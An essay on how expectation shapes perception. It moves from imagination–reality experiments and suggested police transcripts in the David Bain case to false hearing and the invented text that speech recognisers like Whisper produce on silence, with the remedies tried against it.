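Reality monitoring is the ability to tell what one has imagined from what one has perceived. In 1910, Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects on a wall while she secretly projected images of the same objects there, and none of them noticed the projections. The experiment is hard to repeat because participants who learn that a real image might appear start looking for one.

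Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, avoided this problem by testing many people once each. Online participants imagined a striped pattern with a particular tilt while watching flickering noise, and rated how vivid their image was from 1 to 5. On the tenth and last trial, a faint real pattern gradually appeared, tilted either the same way as the imagined one or at right angles to it. Participants first rated vividness as usual, and the researchers then asked whether a pattern had really been on the screen.

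Of the 272 people in the analysis, 41% said the pattern was real when it matched what they were imagining, compared with 25% when it did not. If the brain kept imagined and perceived signals apart, the match should have made no difference. If it discounted input that matched the imagined pattern, as Perky's result suggests, a match should have made people less likely to call the pattern real.

Dijkstra and Fleming propose that the two signals add up, and that people judge the total against a threshold:

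combined signal = imagery + (weight × input)

judge it real if the combined signal is above the threshold

With a threshold of 2.5 and a weight of 1, imagery of 2 plus a faint input of 1 gives 3, which feels real. Imagery of 2.7 also feels real, even with no input. Imagery of 1 plus the same faint input gives only 2, so the person mistakes a real pattern for imagination. The model therefore predicts errors in both directions, most often when imagery is unusually strong or the real input is weak.

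A second experiment with 339 people left out the real pattern altogether. About 40 of them still reported one. The average vividness ratings from both experiments support the idea that strength matters, but they fit a single fixed threshold less well:

| Final trial | Judgment | Vividness on earlier trials | Vividness on the final trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching real pattern | Real | 2.11 | 3.12 |
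| Matching real pattern | Imagined | 2.48 | 2.16 |
| No pattern | Real | 2.78 | 2.80 |
| No pattern | Imagined | 2.24 | 2.29 |

If the threshold for calling something real were fixed, people whose imagery is usually vivid should call more things real. They did when there was no pattern, but when there was one, the people who called it real had reported weaker imagery beforehand, and their ratings then rose by a full point. They may have been comparing the final trial with their own earlier ones. Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that the threshold shifts with context. This might also explain why Perky's participants, who had little reason to expect a hidden projector, attributed everything to imagination.

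Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024), in *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, added confidence ratings to a similar task to test whether people have any insight into these errors. The ratings did not separate imagination from reality.

In 2025, Dijkstra and other researchers looked for the threshold in the brain. According to Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality*, participants in a scanner imagined stripes and reported whether real ones were on the screen, as they were half the time. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a region behind the temples, predicted whether people judged a pattern to be real, even when they had only imagined it. The researchers think the anterior insula compares this "reality signal" with a threshold. If so, people should mistake imagination for reality when the signal is too strong or the threshold is too low.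 Dijkstra suggests that a badly set threshold may contribute to hallucinations in schizophrenia.

Nakamura and Lau (2025), in *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence*, say the study shows that the judgment depends on signals in the fusiform gyrus, but brain scans alone cannot establish that. Dijkstra told Scientific American that the team still needs to test whether stimulating the region makes things seem more or less real.

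Strength is unlikely to be the only cue. *Imagery* points out that people can vividly imagine impossible objects without believing in them, and that they can often move an image around at will, which they cannot do with reality. But Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, note that some images come to mind involuntarily and that people also use deliberate control when they pay attention to real things. They conclude that neither strength nor control separates imagination from perception in every case.

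Filling in at the blind spot gives people even fewer cues than imagination does that their own brain produced what they see. People who imagine stripes usually know that they chose to, but nobody chooses to complete a pattern across the blind spot. The filled-in part is also surrounded by a strong, real pattern. If people judge whether a pattern is real by its strength, we should expect them to accept the filled-in part as real, although these experiments tested imagined patterns and not the blind spot.

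People are more cautious when they can see what is hiding the missing part of an object. *Low confidence for perceptual completion of partially occluded objects* reports low confidence in such cases. In a commentary on the 1998 review, Greg Davis and Jon Driver describe showing people two grey segments on either side of a white bar. When the bar appeared to be in front, people saw a single ellipse continuing behind it, but no grey on the bar. When the segments appeared to be in front, people saw grey spread across the bar, where there was none. A visible cover can thus show viewers which part they are inferring. They have no such reliable cue at the blind spot, because they cannot see the gap.

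## Unclear recordings heard through a suggested transcript

Warren's listeners heard a missing "s" because their knowledge of English led them to expect it. In a criminal trial, the expectation can come from a detective's transcript. Police have little control over sound quality when they record people secretly, so the recordings are often hard to make out. Australian courts let investigators supply a transcript to help the jury. The phonetician Helen Fraser, who directs a research centre on language evidence at the University of Melbourne, has spent much of her career studying how these transcripts affect the people who read them.

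Under the rule the High Court of Australia set out in *Butera*, a case about recordings in other languages, the recording is the evidence of the conversation, and a transcript is only a means of "assisting in the perception and understanding of the evidence" (McMahon and Fraser, 2023). Judges therefore tell jurors to listen carefully and reach their own conclusion. The detective who wrote the transcript counts as an "ad hoc expert" because they have played the recording many times. Repeated listening is a doubtful qualification, since Warren and Obusek's listeners hardly improved at detecting a restored sound over four hearings. French and Fraser (2018), in *Why "Ad Hoc Experts" Should Not Provide Transcripts of Indistinct Forensic Audio*, consider such transcripts highly prone to error.

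The *Butera* rule works if a transcript only draws attention to sounds that are in the recording. If the transcript supplies the words, jurors will mistake a detective's opinion for something they heard themselves. *Assisting listeners to hear words that aren't there* (Fraser, 2018) discusses a murder trial in which a detective had wrongly transcribed a phrase in a secret recording. Research that came too late to affect the verdict showed that people who read the wrong phrase tended to hear it, especially if they knew or assumed something about the case, and used it in judging whether the speaker was guilty.

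### The disputed words in David Bain's emergency call

In 1994 David Bain rang 111, New Zealand's emergency number, and said he had found his parents and siblings dead. The following year a jury convicted him of murdering them. In 2007 the Privy Council in London quashed the convictions. While police were preparing for a retrial, a detective replayed the call at a sound studio and thought he heard "I shot the prick" in four seconds of heavy breathing.

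Nobody had reported those words in the previous thirteen years. According to the Otago Daily Times' *Sounds on 111 call irrelevant*, a studio employee also heard them, but the ambulance officer who took the original call had not. When police told him about the words and asked him to check the recording, he heard "I shot the prick I shot" and was stunned that he had missed it.

Two speech scientists who advised the prosecution said people could hear the sounds as those words with a little effort. They noted that Bain had spoken part of his telephone number in a similar way, on an outgoing breath. But they thought it entirely possible that the sounds were only breath, shaped by chance movements of the tongue and lips. Neither an expert nor a layperson could tell which it was by listening, so they advised against putting the phrase to a jury. The NZ Herald reports that the main prosecution expert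 compared it to an image glimpsed in a cloud.

The trial judge and the Court of Appeal both decided that the jury could hear the passage, but without a transcript. The appeal judges already knew what to listen for when they heard it, and wrote that the sounds "can undoubtedly be heard as an inculpatory sentence". They also remarked that only the detective, and perhaps the studio staff, seemed to have heard the sentence without prompting.

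In 2009, the Supreme Court of New Zealand overruled the lower courts and ordered the disputed material cut from the recording (Courts of New Zealand, *David Cullen Bain v The Queen*, 2009). The retrial went ahead without it, and the jury found Bain not guilty.

*Sounds and unsoundness* (2009), a commentary on a New Zealand criminal law blog, explains why all five Supreme Court judges wanted the passage excluded. Three held that the sounds were not relevant, because the experts could not say whether they were words. The other two thought the sounds were relevant but too likely to mislead. One of them, Justice McGrath, feared that jurors would jump to the conclusion that they were hearing a confession and give it too much weight in a case that was otherwise almost entirely circumstantial.

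The court had to consider both how strongly the sounds indicated a confession and how strongly a confession would indicate guilt. The commentary overlooks the first question when it objects to treating the sounds as relevant but of slight value. It argues that a confession is powerful evidence, so the recording should have high value if a jury could reasonably hear one. But if a guilty man's confession and an innocent man's gasp would leave the same sounds on the tape, the recording is not evidence of guilt either way, however damning the words would have been. If a confession were slightly more likely to produce those sounds, the recording would be relevant but weak.

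Price (2009), in *Breathless reporting?*, points out that every judge who listened to the recording would have let the jury hear it, while the five who excluded it had not listened. He asks whether this made their decision less complete or more dispassionate. Their reasoning suggests it was more dispassionate. They accepted from the lower courts that people could hear the sounds as an admission, but held that this impression could not outweigh the experts' evidence. Listening to it themselves would have added little, because they already knew that people who expected the phrase could hear it.

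### Testing the phrase on people who had not read it

After the trial, the recording became public and researchers could use it. In *Interpretation of a Crisis Call*, Fraser, Stevenson and Marks (2011) revealed the evidence to 190 people in stages and asked them for a verdict. Almost nobody heard "I shot the prick" unprompted. Many did after reading it, and they kept that impression even after learning of evidence that the transcript was wrong. The impression also had a significant effect on their verdicts.

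A smaller experiment tested the effect of the words without the story of the murders. In *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming*, Fraser and Kinoshita (2021) played a 15-second extract to 50 students in Canberra, most of whom were taking an introductory course in forensic linguistics. The students had a transcript of the clear parts, with the four disputed seconds marked, and could replay the extract as often as they liked. They first listened without any suggestion. They then learned that some people heard a particular phrase, listened again and judged whether the speaker might have said it. Finally, they did the same with a second phrase.

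One group of 25 received "I shot the prick" first and "I can't breathe" second, and the other group received them in reverse. Some experts in the Bain case had tentatively proposed "I can't breathe", which fits the sounds better but may also be wrong.

Without a suggestion, none of the 50 listeners heard "I shot the prick". About a third heard "I can't breathe", and 19 heard no words. When the first group then read "I shot the prick", around half accepted it, nearly all with some confidence. All but one of those who accepted it changed their minds again after the next suggestion. In the other group, 84% accepted "I can't breathe", yet around half accepted "I shot the prick" a few minutes later. The number who heard no words fell from 19 to seven after one suggestion and to six after two.

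Courts sometimes give jurors two rival transcripts and let them choose the better one, but the results cast doubt on this practice. In the group that read "I shot the prick" first, nine people had heard "I can't breathe" without prompting, and only four still heard it after reading the other phrase. When the researchers then suggested "I can't breathe", 68% accepted it, compared with 84% of those who had not yet read "I shot the prick". With groups of 25, that difference is only four people, but Fraser and Kinoshita report a similar finding from the 2011 experiment.

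The question asked whether the speaker *might* have said something, so a student who answered "yes" may only have been agreeing that it was possible. The confidence ratings make this less likely, but the experiment had no measure like Samuel's d′ to separate what people heard from what they were willing to accept. The difference may matter little for a jury, since hearing the words or merely accepting them can lead to a conviction.

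Fraser and Kinoshita also write that the experts in the case agreed the phrase was inaccurate, and they cite later work as confirmation. Newspaper accounts of the judgment support only the weaker claim that the experts agreed nobody could tell whether it was accurate. So the students who accepted the phrase may not have been wrong about what Bain said, but their confidence was still unjustified because it depended on which phrase they had just read.

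Listeners in court are probably more easily misled than these students, who knew they were in a perception experiment and had first heard the extract without a suggestion. Lawyers and judges usually get a recording and its transcript together, and the legal safeguards rely on them to catch the transcript's errors. Fraser and Kinoshita therefore want trained, accredited specialists to produce the transcripts from the start, with police contributing at a controlled stage. They think having an expert check a police transcript afterwards would not be enough.

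The Bain ruling kept one passage from the jury in that case but did not change how Australian courts handle transcripts. In 2023, McMahon and Fraser still described the legal safeguards as inadequate and possibly counterproductive.

### False hearing in younger and older adults

Psychologists have studied similar errors with single words, where they know exactly what the speaker said. Rogers, Jacoby and Sommers (2012), in *Frequent false hearing by older adults*, taught people pairs of related words, such as "barn" and "hay". The participants later heard "barn" clearly, followed by either "hay" or the similar-sounding "pay" in noise. Other trials used unrelated words as a neutral comparison. The participants said what they had heard and how sure they were. The researchers used the term false hearing for cases where participants misheard a word but were highly confident that they had heard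 it correctly.

Older adults were more prone to false hearing than younger ones. This difference remained when the researchers reduced the noise for older adults until both groups did equally well on the neutral words, so poorer hearing alone does not explain it.

An overall score would not reveal this kind of difference. Suppose context correctly predicts 90 words out of 100. A listener who ignores the context and catches nine words in ten by ear would get the same score as one who hears nothing and always gives the expected word.

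| Listener | Expected words correct (of 90) | Unexpected words correct (of 10) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the sound | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Uses only the context | 90 | 0 | 90 |

Both score 90%, and nobody would notice a difference in everyday conversation. The second listener does better whenever the context points to the right word. This listener is not using the sound at all, but that only becomes apparent when a word is unexpected. Rogers and colleagues interpret their results similarly: older adults gain more from helpful context because they lean towards answers that fit it, not because they use it more skilfully.

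Sommers and other colleagues found the same age difference in 2015 with whole sentences. In *Using Eye-Tracking to Investigate an Activation-Based Account of False Hearing*, Failes and Sommers (2022) played listeners sentences such as "The shepherd watched his sheath", with noise over the last word. They set the noise for each person so that the person got about half the words right when the sentence gave no clue, and they warned everyone that some sentences would be misleading. Both age groups still reported words like "sheep" that nobody had said, and older adults were completely certain of a false hearing four times as often as younger ones (16% against 4%).

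Misleading sentences outnumbered helpful ones three to one in that experiment, so a listener who had fully adjusted would have taken a sentence about a shepherd as a reason to expect a word other than "sheep". People instead kept the expectations that serve them well outside the laboratory.

Failes and Sommers then tracked the eye movements of 23 younger and 19 older adults as they chose between four pictures. As they heard a sentence like "She put the toys in the...", both groups looked more and more at the picture of a box. If the last word was "fox", younger adults were better at looking away from the box. The researchers conclude that false hearing partly reflects a weaker ability to suppress an expected word.

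Van Os, Kray and Demberg (2021) offer a different explanation in *Mishearing as a Side Effect of Rational Language Comprehension in Noise*. Even an ideal listener relies more on context when the sound is unclear. Older people have more experience of language and often poorer hearing, so they may be right to rely more on context too, even though this causes some mishearing.

They tested this on 87 native German speakers aged 18 to 68. In one misleading sentence, the only thing still free at the hotel pool was a "Liebe" (love), where listeners would expect a "Liege" (lounger). When the spoken and expected words differed in a vowel, which is easier to hear in noise, the odds of reporting the spoken word instead of the expected one were nearly five times higher than when they differed in a consonant like "b" or "g". This difference should not appear if false hearing comes from a general failure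 of control.

This shows that listeners use the sound when they can, but not that they give it the right weight. Someone who always gave context twice its proper weight would also make fewer mistakes with clearer sounds. Van Os and colleagues add that most other wrong answers did not fit the sentence, by 341 to 208 in the loudest noise, which suggests that people were not simply guessing from context. But that count leaves out the similar-sounding alternatives, which are the words that context favours in misleading sentences. They also predicted that the advantage of vowels would grow with age, but it shrank.

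Confidence ratings are a better guide to whether people allow for the influence of context. On a scale from 1 to 4, participants' average confidence was 3.5 when they reported the spoken word. It was somewhat lower, at 3.0, when they mistakenly reported its similar-sounding partner, which is the error of interest here, and much lower, at 1.8, when they gave other wrong answers.

### Counting the same expectation twice

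A juror who reads "I shot the prick" in a transcript and then hears it in the recording will naturally take this as confirmation that the transcript is right. But reading the phrase may have caused the juror to hear it, and in that case it is questionable whether hearing it supports the transcript.

Suppose that a juror has good reason, before listening, to think it four times as probable that a suspect said a certain phrase as that he did not. The prior odds are 4 to 1. Suppose also that the juror would hear the phrase whatever the suspect said, because the recording is so unclear and the expectation so strong. The likelihood ratio is then 1:

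4/1 × 1 = 4/1, or 80%

The juror should be exactly as confident as before. If the juror instead treats the experience as new evidence worth another 4 to 1, the result is:

4/1 × 4/1 = 16/1, or 94%

In a hundred such cases, this juror would expect to make about six errors but would make about twenty. Someone in the kitchen example made the same mistake by treating another listener's report as independent. But the juror has no second person to question, and the evidence seems to come from their own ears.

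Hearing a suggested phrase can be weak evidence that the speaker said it, even if the suggestion doesn't work on every listener. If half of all listeners hear the phrase when the speaker did not say it, hearing it is worth at most 2 to 1, even if everyone hears it when the speaker did. If Fraser and Kinoshita are right that Bain never said "I shot the prick", their results indicate that about half of listeners hear it after it is suggested. Starting from odds of 4 to 1, the juror could then reach at most 8 to 1, or 89%.

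Hearing the phrase without a suggestion would be much stronger evidence that Bain said it, since none of the 50 students heard it unprompted. This is presumably why the detective's discovery seemed important. But he was working on the prosecution of a man suspected of shooting his family, and many others had listened to the call without hearing a confession. The students' failure to hear the phrase is weaker evidence that Bain never said it, because people often fail to make out unclear speech.

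A juror can also count the same expectation more than twice. Suppose the 4 to 1 odds come from the other evidence against a suspect. A detective who knows that evidence hears an incriminating phrase because of it and writes the phrase down. A juror who counts the other evidence, the transcript, and their own experience of hearing the phrase, at 4 to 1 each, arrives at 64 to 1, or more than 98%. The correct odds are still 4 to 1, and agreement among twelve jurors who have all read the transcript does not raise them. Fraser and Kinoshita warn that the detective may also know things that the court would not admit as evidence, and that these can reach the jury through the transcript.

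### Is the juror justified in believing what they hear?

These calculations show what a juror should conclude if they know how the experience arose. Most jurors will not know, and philosophers disagree about what people in that position are justified in believing.

In Susanna Siegel's best-known example, from a 2012 paper on perception and justification, Jill believes for no good reason that Jack is angry with her. When she sees him, her belief makes his neutral face look angry, and she concludes that she was right. Siegel doubts that Jill now has better grounds for her belief, and compares her to someone who starts a rumour and later takes hearing it back as confirmation.

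In *The Rationality of Perception* (2017), Siegel develops this into a general argument. A conclusion is only as well founded as the beliefs a person infers it from. If experiences can depend on earlier beliefs in much the same way, they can inherit the same weaknesses, and an experience that comes from an unfounded belief gives less support than an ordinary one. One objection is that nobody reasons their way to an experience, since Jill just opens her eyes and Jack looks angry. Siegel replies that people are often unaware of the inferences behind their beliefs too, and we still judge those beliefs reasonable or unreasonable.

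James Pryor, by contrast, holds that having an experience as of something being so is enough to give a person some justification for believing it, unless they have evidence against it or reason to distrust the experience. Michael Huemer extends the principle to whatever seems true to someone. The view is attractive partly because it explains how young children can know what they see without any theory of how vision works. On this view, Jill is justified in believing that Jack is angry if she has no idea that her original belief affects how he looks to her. To her, the situation is just like seeing an angry man, and it would be odd for her to ignore that, though we can still blame her for the original belief.

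A third view, reliabilism, comes from Alvin Goldman's work in the 1970s. It holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually yields true beliefs. On this view, expectation is harmful only if it makes perception less reliable. If Jill's belief makes her see anger where there is none, her experience does not justify her conclusion. But a mechanic who hears a fault in a noisy engine more accurately because he expects it is in a better position than someone with no expectations.

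In the courtroom case, Siegel's account fits the detective best. If he heard the phrase because he already believed, on poor grounds, that Bain was guilty, he resembles Jill. A juror differs because trusting an official transcript may be reasonable. Siegel could reply that the juror's experience is still only as good as the transcript. But a reasonable expectation can be double-counted just as easily as an unreasonable one, and the 4 to 1 prior in the calculation was a reasonable one. The comparison with the rumour therefore fits the juror better than the claim that bad beliefs weaken experiences.

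Pryor and Huemer's view gives different answers depending on what the juror knows. A juror who has heard the experts explain how suggestion works has a reason to distrust the experience, so it no longer justifies believing that Bain confessed. A juror who has only heard the judge say "listen carefully and decide for yourself" may be justified in believing it. A court could therefore keep its jurors justified by not telling them about the problem. Defenders can answer that they are describing what is reasonable for the juror to believe, and that a court may have good reason to exclude a recording that would mislead a reasonable person. A more practical difficulty is that people in the 2011 experiment kept hearing the phrase after learning of evidence against it.

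For a reliabilist, whether a belief is justified depends largely on how we describe the process that produced it. Hearing what someone says is highly reliable, but hearing words in four seconds of gasping with a police transcript as a guide probably isn't, and the judge has to decide which description applies. If listeners simply hear whatever the transcript suggests, their experience is right exactly as often as the transcript is. An 80% success rate may justify a belief without justifying 94% confidence in it. Nobody knows the actual rate for police transcripts, because a secret recording seldom comes with an independent record of what people said.

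## Speech recognition programs that transcribe silence

Errors in speech recognition programs are easier to count than errors in police transcripts, because researchers can give a program a recording in which nobody speaks and know that any words in the output are invented.

Zolkepli tested OpenAI's Whisper on room tone, music and other sounds. The large-v3 version wrote words for 97.0% of 600 music clips, a few of which may contain singing, and for 89.9% of 1,168 other clips that people had checked for voices. Several newer programs make fewer errors on ordinary speech, but they cover fewer languages or have more restrictive licences. Large-v3 still gets about 4.6 million downloads a month.

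### How Whisper turns sound into text

Whisper is a sequence-to-sequence model, meaning it converts one sequence (sound) into another (text). OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, paired with whatever transcripts came with it (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*). The program cuts a recording into 30-second segments and measures the strength of 80 frequency bands every hundredth of a second. A neural network called the encoder turns these measurements into lists of numbers that represent the sound.

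A second network, the decoder, writes the transcript one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. At each step the decoder gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, which *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025) writes as:

p = P(next token given the tokens so far, h, c)

Here h is the encoder's output and c is a short set of instructions, such as the language. In the simplest setting, the program adds the most probable token to the text and repeats. It stops when the most probable token is the one that marks the end of the transcript.

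Radford and colleagues call the decoder an "audio-conditional language model". An ordinary language model predicts text from earlier text, and this one also uses sound. They trained it on preceding text, hoping it would learn to use context when the sound is ambiguous, as the listener in the kitchen used the conversation about oranges.

Suppose the text so far is "thanks for". By Bayes' rule, the probability of each possible next word should be proportional to:

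P(word given the text so far) × P(sound given the word and the text so far)

Whisper doesn't calculate these factors separately, because it learned from examples to estimate the final probability directly. But the rule shows what happens when the sound is uninformative. If somebody clearly says "coming", the second factor is much larger for "coming" than for "watching", which makes "coming" the more probable word. If the recording is silent, the second factor is about the same for both words, so only the language prior makes one more probable than the other.

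Silence is strong evidence that there is no next word. Whisper can indicate this by ending the transcript at once or by predicting a special marker that OpenAI trained it to use for segments without speech. However, OpenAI trained it on only a sample of the speechless segments it had, and Zolkepli argues that stopping is what the decoder does worst. Warren's listeners were better at recognizing silence, since many noticed a silent gap even in the middle of a sentence.

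### Why the invented text resembles subtitles

Barański and colleagues ran large-v3 on 301,317 clips without speech, including silence, noise, animals and machines. The model wrote text for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up about 35% of this text. Less common outputs included "subtitles by the amara org community", which credits a group of volunteer subtitlers, and "i m not sure what i m doing here".

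The subtitle credit, like "thanks for watching", probably comes from the video transcriptions in Whisper's training data. A general knowledge of English would not produce it. The researchers scored each phrase with a simple language model built from Wikipedia, which gave the credit a far lower probability than "thank you". Subtitlers put credits and thanks at the end of a video, often over music or silence, so a program that learns from these files would learn to associate such text with sounds that contain no speech. If Whisper did learn this, it not only falls back on a prior when evidence is missing but also treats silence as evidence for a subtitle credit.

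OpenAI had met a similar problem before releasing Whisper. Early versions guessed speakers' names because many of the training transcripts included them. The guesses were plausible but almost always wrong, since half a minute of sound rarely reveals who is talking. Radford and colleagues stopped this by briefly training the model on transcripts without speakers' names.

The sound has some influence on the invented text. "Meow" was among the fifteen most common outputs, and clips of animals often produced words like "woof". But when Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 clips to different lengths, at most 31% of the invented text matched what the same clip had produced at its original length. Whisper wrote text for 52.1% of the one-second versions, 11.6% of the ten-second versions and 62.3% of the thirty-second versions. If the program were responding to a bark or an engine, its output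 should not depend so much on the clip's length.

These rates also depend on what researchers count. Zolkepli found that large-v3 produced at least a punctuation mark for all 1,810 of his clips without speech, including the 38% of room-tone clips for which it wrote no words.

### Invented sentences in recordings of real speech

Most recordings that people want transcribed contain speech, which makes invented text rarer and harder to find. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) looked for it in interviews with 437 people, some with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They cut the interviews into 13,140 segments averaging ten seconds and ran them through OpenAI's Whisper service in April and May 2023.

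The researchers had noticed that text Whisper invented often changed from one run to the next, while correct text stayed the same. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first transcript went on to describe combining softened butter in a large mixing bowl, and the second described dipping sticks in egg wash. The researchers therefore searched for segments whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than what the person had said, and checked these by hand. They confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%, which is rounded to about 1% in the paper's summary. The true figure was probably higher, because this method misses text that Whisper invented identically both times.

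The 187 segments produced 312 transcripts with invented text, and the researchers judged 38% of these harmful. Some described violence, some made up names, family relationships or illnesses, and some imitated a video presenter or pointed readers to a website. When one speaker was unsure whether a boy would take an umbrella, the transcript described someone who "killed a number of people". The researchers judged the harm the text could cause if somebody relied on it, and did not look for people who had been harmed.

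Whisper invented text for 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from speakers without it. Koenecke and colleagues suggest that pauses are the reason, since on average 41% of the length of an aphasia recording contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% for the others. But pauses seem to explain only part of the difference. Among speakers with aphasia, segments with invented text were only slightly more voiceless than the rest (42.4% compared with 40.6%). In a statistical model, invented text was associated with pauses, but also with the number of words spoken.

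In December 2023, the transcripts of only 12 of the 187 segments still contained invented text. About five in six of the earlier transcripts of these segments had contained some, so chance cannot explain the drop. Koenecke and colleagues attribute it to an update to Whisper the month before. They also ran the 187 segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI, found no comparable inventions, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time.

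That comparison favoured the other companies' programs, because the researchers had chosen the segments on which Whisper failed, and another program might fail on different ones. Zolkepli saw this even between two versions of Whisper. The smaller "turbo" version got stuck repeating itself on only 17.2% of the clips where large-v3 had done so.

More recent work shows that other recognisers invent text too. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) tested four versions of Whisper and three Nvidia recognisers on recordings of companies' earnings calls. Two people independently compared each transcript with the audio and marked any text that corresponded to nothing in it, and a third settled disagreements. All seven programs invented text, in 21.4% to 43.8% of the 3,611 clips depending on the program. The researchers had picked clips on which the programs disagreed, so these rates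 don't show how often the programs invent text in ordinary use. All seven invented some of the same phrases, including "thank you", "okay" and "question". A reader would be much less likely to notice these in a business call than an invented subtitle credit.

### Why word error rate hides invented text

Developers usually judge recognisers by their word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

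The formula does not work for silence, because it would divide by zero. Test collections also tend to leave silence out. Zolkepli examined two collections drawn partly or wholly from YouTube and found clear cases of invented or endlessly repeated text in 54.70% of clips from the one that included all kinds of sound, but in only 0.41% of clips from the one that had been cut down to speech.

Even when there is speech, the formula counts all words equally. If a doctor dictates 1,000 words and the program adds "the patient is allergic to penicillin", those six words raise the error rate by 0.6 percentage points, as much as writing "a" instead of "the" six times. Koenecke and colleagues point out that a reader who sees "orchestra violence" can work out that the speaker said "violins". A reader of the doctor's transcript would have no similar clue that the allergy was invented.

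Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, measured both kinds of error for 20 recognisers. They used the language model GPT-4o mini to compare each transcript with the correct one and decide whether it contained invented text. Some of their results were:

| Recogniser | Recordings | Word error rate | Examples with invented text |
|---|---|---|---|
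| Whisper large-v3 | Audiobooks | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| Whisper large-v3 | Medical consultations | 19.2% | 4.5% |
| Whisper large-v3 | Court hearings | 18.8% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2-Audio | Medical consultations | 25.5% | 22.8% |

Whisper had almost the same word error rate for the medical consultations as for the court hearings, but it invented text more than three times as often for the hearings. A clinic using word error rate to choose between Whisper and Qwen2-Audio, a language model that also accepts sound, would see a difference of about six points, but would not learn that Qwen2-Audio invented text five times as often as Whisper.

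Both programs did far worse on medical conversations than on audiobooks. Atwany and colleagues measured how much each set of recordings differed from audiobooks in the models' internal representations, a difference known as distribution shift. The increase in invented text correlated with this shift at 0.91. This fits the idea that programs rely on learned patterns when the sound is unfamiliar, but unfamiliar recordings are often noisier too, and a correlation cannot separate the effect of unfamiliarity from the effect of noise.

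The exact percentages also depend on the judge. GPT-4o mini agreed with a human annotator in about 60% of cases, while two humans agreed in 71%. In one medical example, the speaker said "probably i i had asthma" and a program wrote "What about Erasmus?" Atwany and colleagues count this as invented, although "Erasmus" sounds quite like "had asthma". Under the stricter rule in *HALAS*, it might count as a mishearing.

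### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to remove the silence before the recogniser receives the recording. A voice-activity detector is a separate program that marks which parts contain speech. In their 2025 paper, Barański and colleagues added sounds without speech before or after short spoken clips and compared several remedies:

| Remedy | Clips with detected inventions or loops | Word error rate |
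|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 104.8% |
| Whisper's setting for skipping long silences | 14.6% | 39.8% |
| Voice detector WebRTC | 12.5% | 68.3% |
| Voice detector Silero | 0.2% | 8.0% |
| Removing loops and listed phrases | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| Silero, then removing loops and listed phrases | 0.0% | 6.5% |

The first error rate is above 100% because Whisper added so many words. The two zeros mean little because the researchers detected invented phrases with the same list they used to remove them. The word error rates are a fairer comparison, and they show that a good voice detector greatly reduces errors, while a poor one leaves most of them. A detector may also miss a faint voice and delete real speech before it reaches the recogniser.

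Whisper also has its own detector, a no-speech marker whose probability indicates how likely a segment is to contain no speech. OpenAI's software skips a segment if this probability is high, unless the decoder gave a high probability to the words it wrote. This exception protects quiet speech but can let invented phrases through. Some companies run Whisper on other software that lacks these checks. Zolkepli gives the example of vLLM, a program for running AI models on servers.

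Word confidence is the posterior probability that the decoder gives to each word it writes, so either the sound or the prior can make it high. After "thanks for", the decoder might give "watching" 95% whether or not anyone said it. A user who sees 95% may think it measures how clear the recording is, and so mistake the prior for evidence from the sound.

Other automatic checks are also unreliable. The best detector in *HALAS* used activity inside Whisper's decoder. It found 58.5% of the transcripts with invented text, but 46% of its warnings were false. Scoring the text's naturalness with a language model did little better than chance, because invented text is often fluent.

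Lists of invented phrases to delete from transcripts have to leave out expressions that people often use. Barański and colleagues kept "thank you" off their list, although it made up a quarter of the text Whisper invented. Zolkepli collected a longer list of 40,891 phrases in 100 languages. On clips without a voice, 53.6% of large-v3's output exactly matched a listed phrase, but so did roughly a fifth of its output on clips with speech from the same collection. Deleting every match would risk removing real speech.

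Mesolitica, a Malaysian group, retrained Whisper on data that included sounds without speech, and its version wrote words for only 9.3% of Zolkepli's 1,168 voice-free clips. But it correctly transcribed only 41.1% of the stock phrases when people actually said them, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. It also left out all the speech in 58.0% of clips that contained repeated words. In the terms used for Samuel's experiments, the retraining had mostly shifted the response bias, making the program less likely to write anything.

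Zolkepli also tried to improve sensitivity by adding computer-generated recordings of the same stock phrases to the training data, so that the program had to learn to tell when "thanks for watching" was in the sound. He trained 33 pairs of models that differed only in whether their training included these recordings. The recordings reduced invented text in 31 pairs and improved the transcription of spoken phrases in 32. His best model wrote words for one of the 42 room-tone clips and transcribed 82.7% of the phrases correctly. It still wrote words for 47.8% of a harder set of voice-free clips, which he had selected because large-v3 failed on them. The test phrases were also computer-generated, so some of the improvement may not carry over to human voices.

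Retraining can reduce accuracy in ways that may not show in the usual tests. Zolkepli's best model had an error rate of 4.1% on English audiobooks, close to the original model's 3.5%, but its average character error rate across 58 languages rose from 30.5% to 39.8%. Longer training can make English transcription less accurate too. *AURA* (2026) reports that after five rounds of training with an existing method, JoLA, a model invented text for 4.8% of clips of street noise and similar sounds, down from 89.2%, with little effect on its audiobook accuracy. After 25 rounds it invented text for only 1.0% of the clips, but its word error rate on audiobooks had risen from 1.9% to 15.2%. The paper's own method kept that error rate at 4.4% after 25 rounds.

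### Restoring silenced words from the speaker's lips

A recent system also produces words for silent stretches of a recording, but it has other evidence from the same event. Razlighi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Read My Lips*, use video of the speaker's face to restore speech that is missing or buried in noise. Lips leave a lot undecided, since "pat", "bat" and "mat" look nearly identical, so the system combines three programs:

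- A lip reader watches the video and suggests up to ten possible transcripts.
- A language model compares these with the words that are still audible and writes a corrected transcript.
- A generator produces speech to match the lip movements, where possible in the speaker's own voice.

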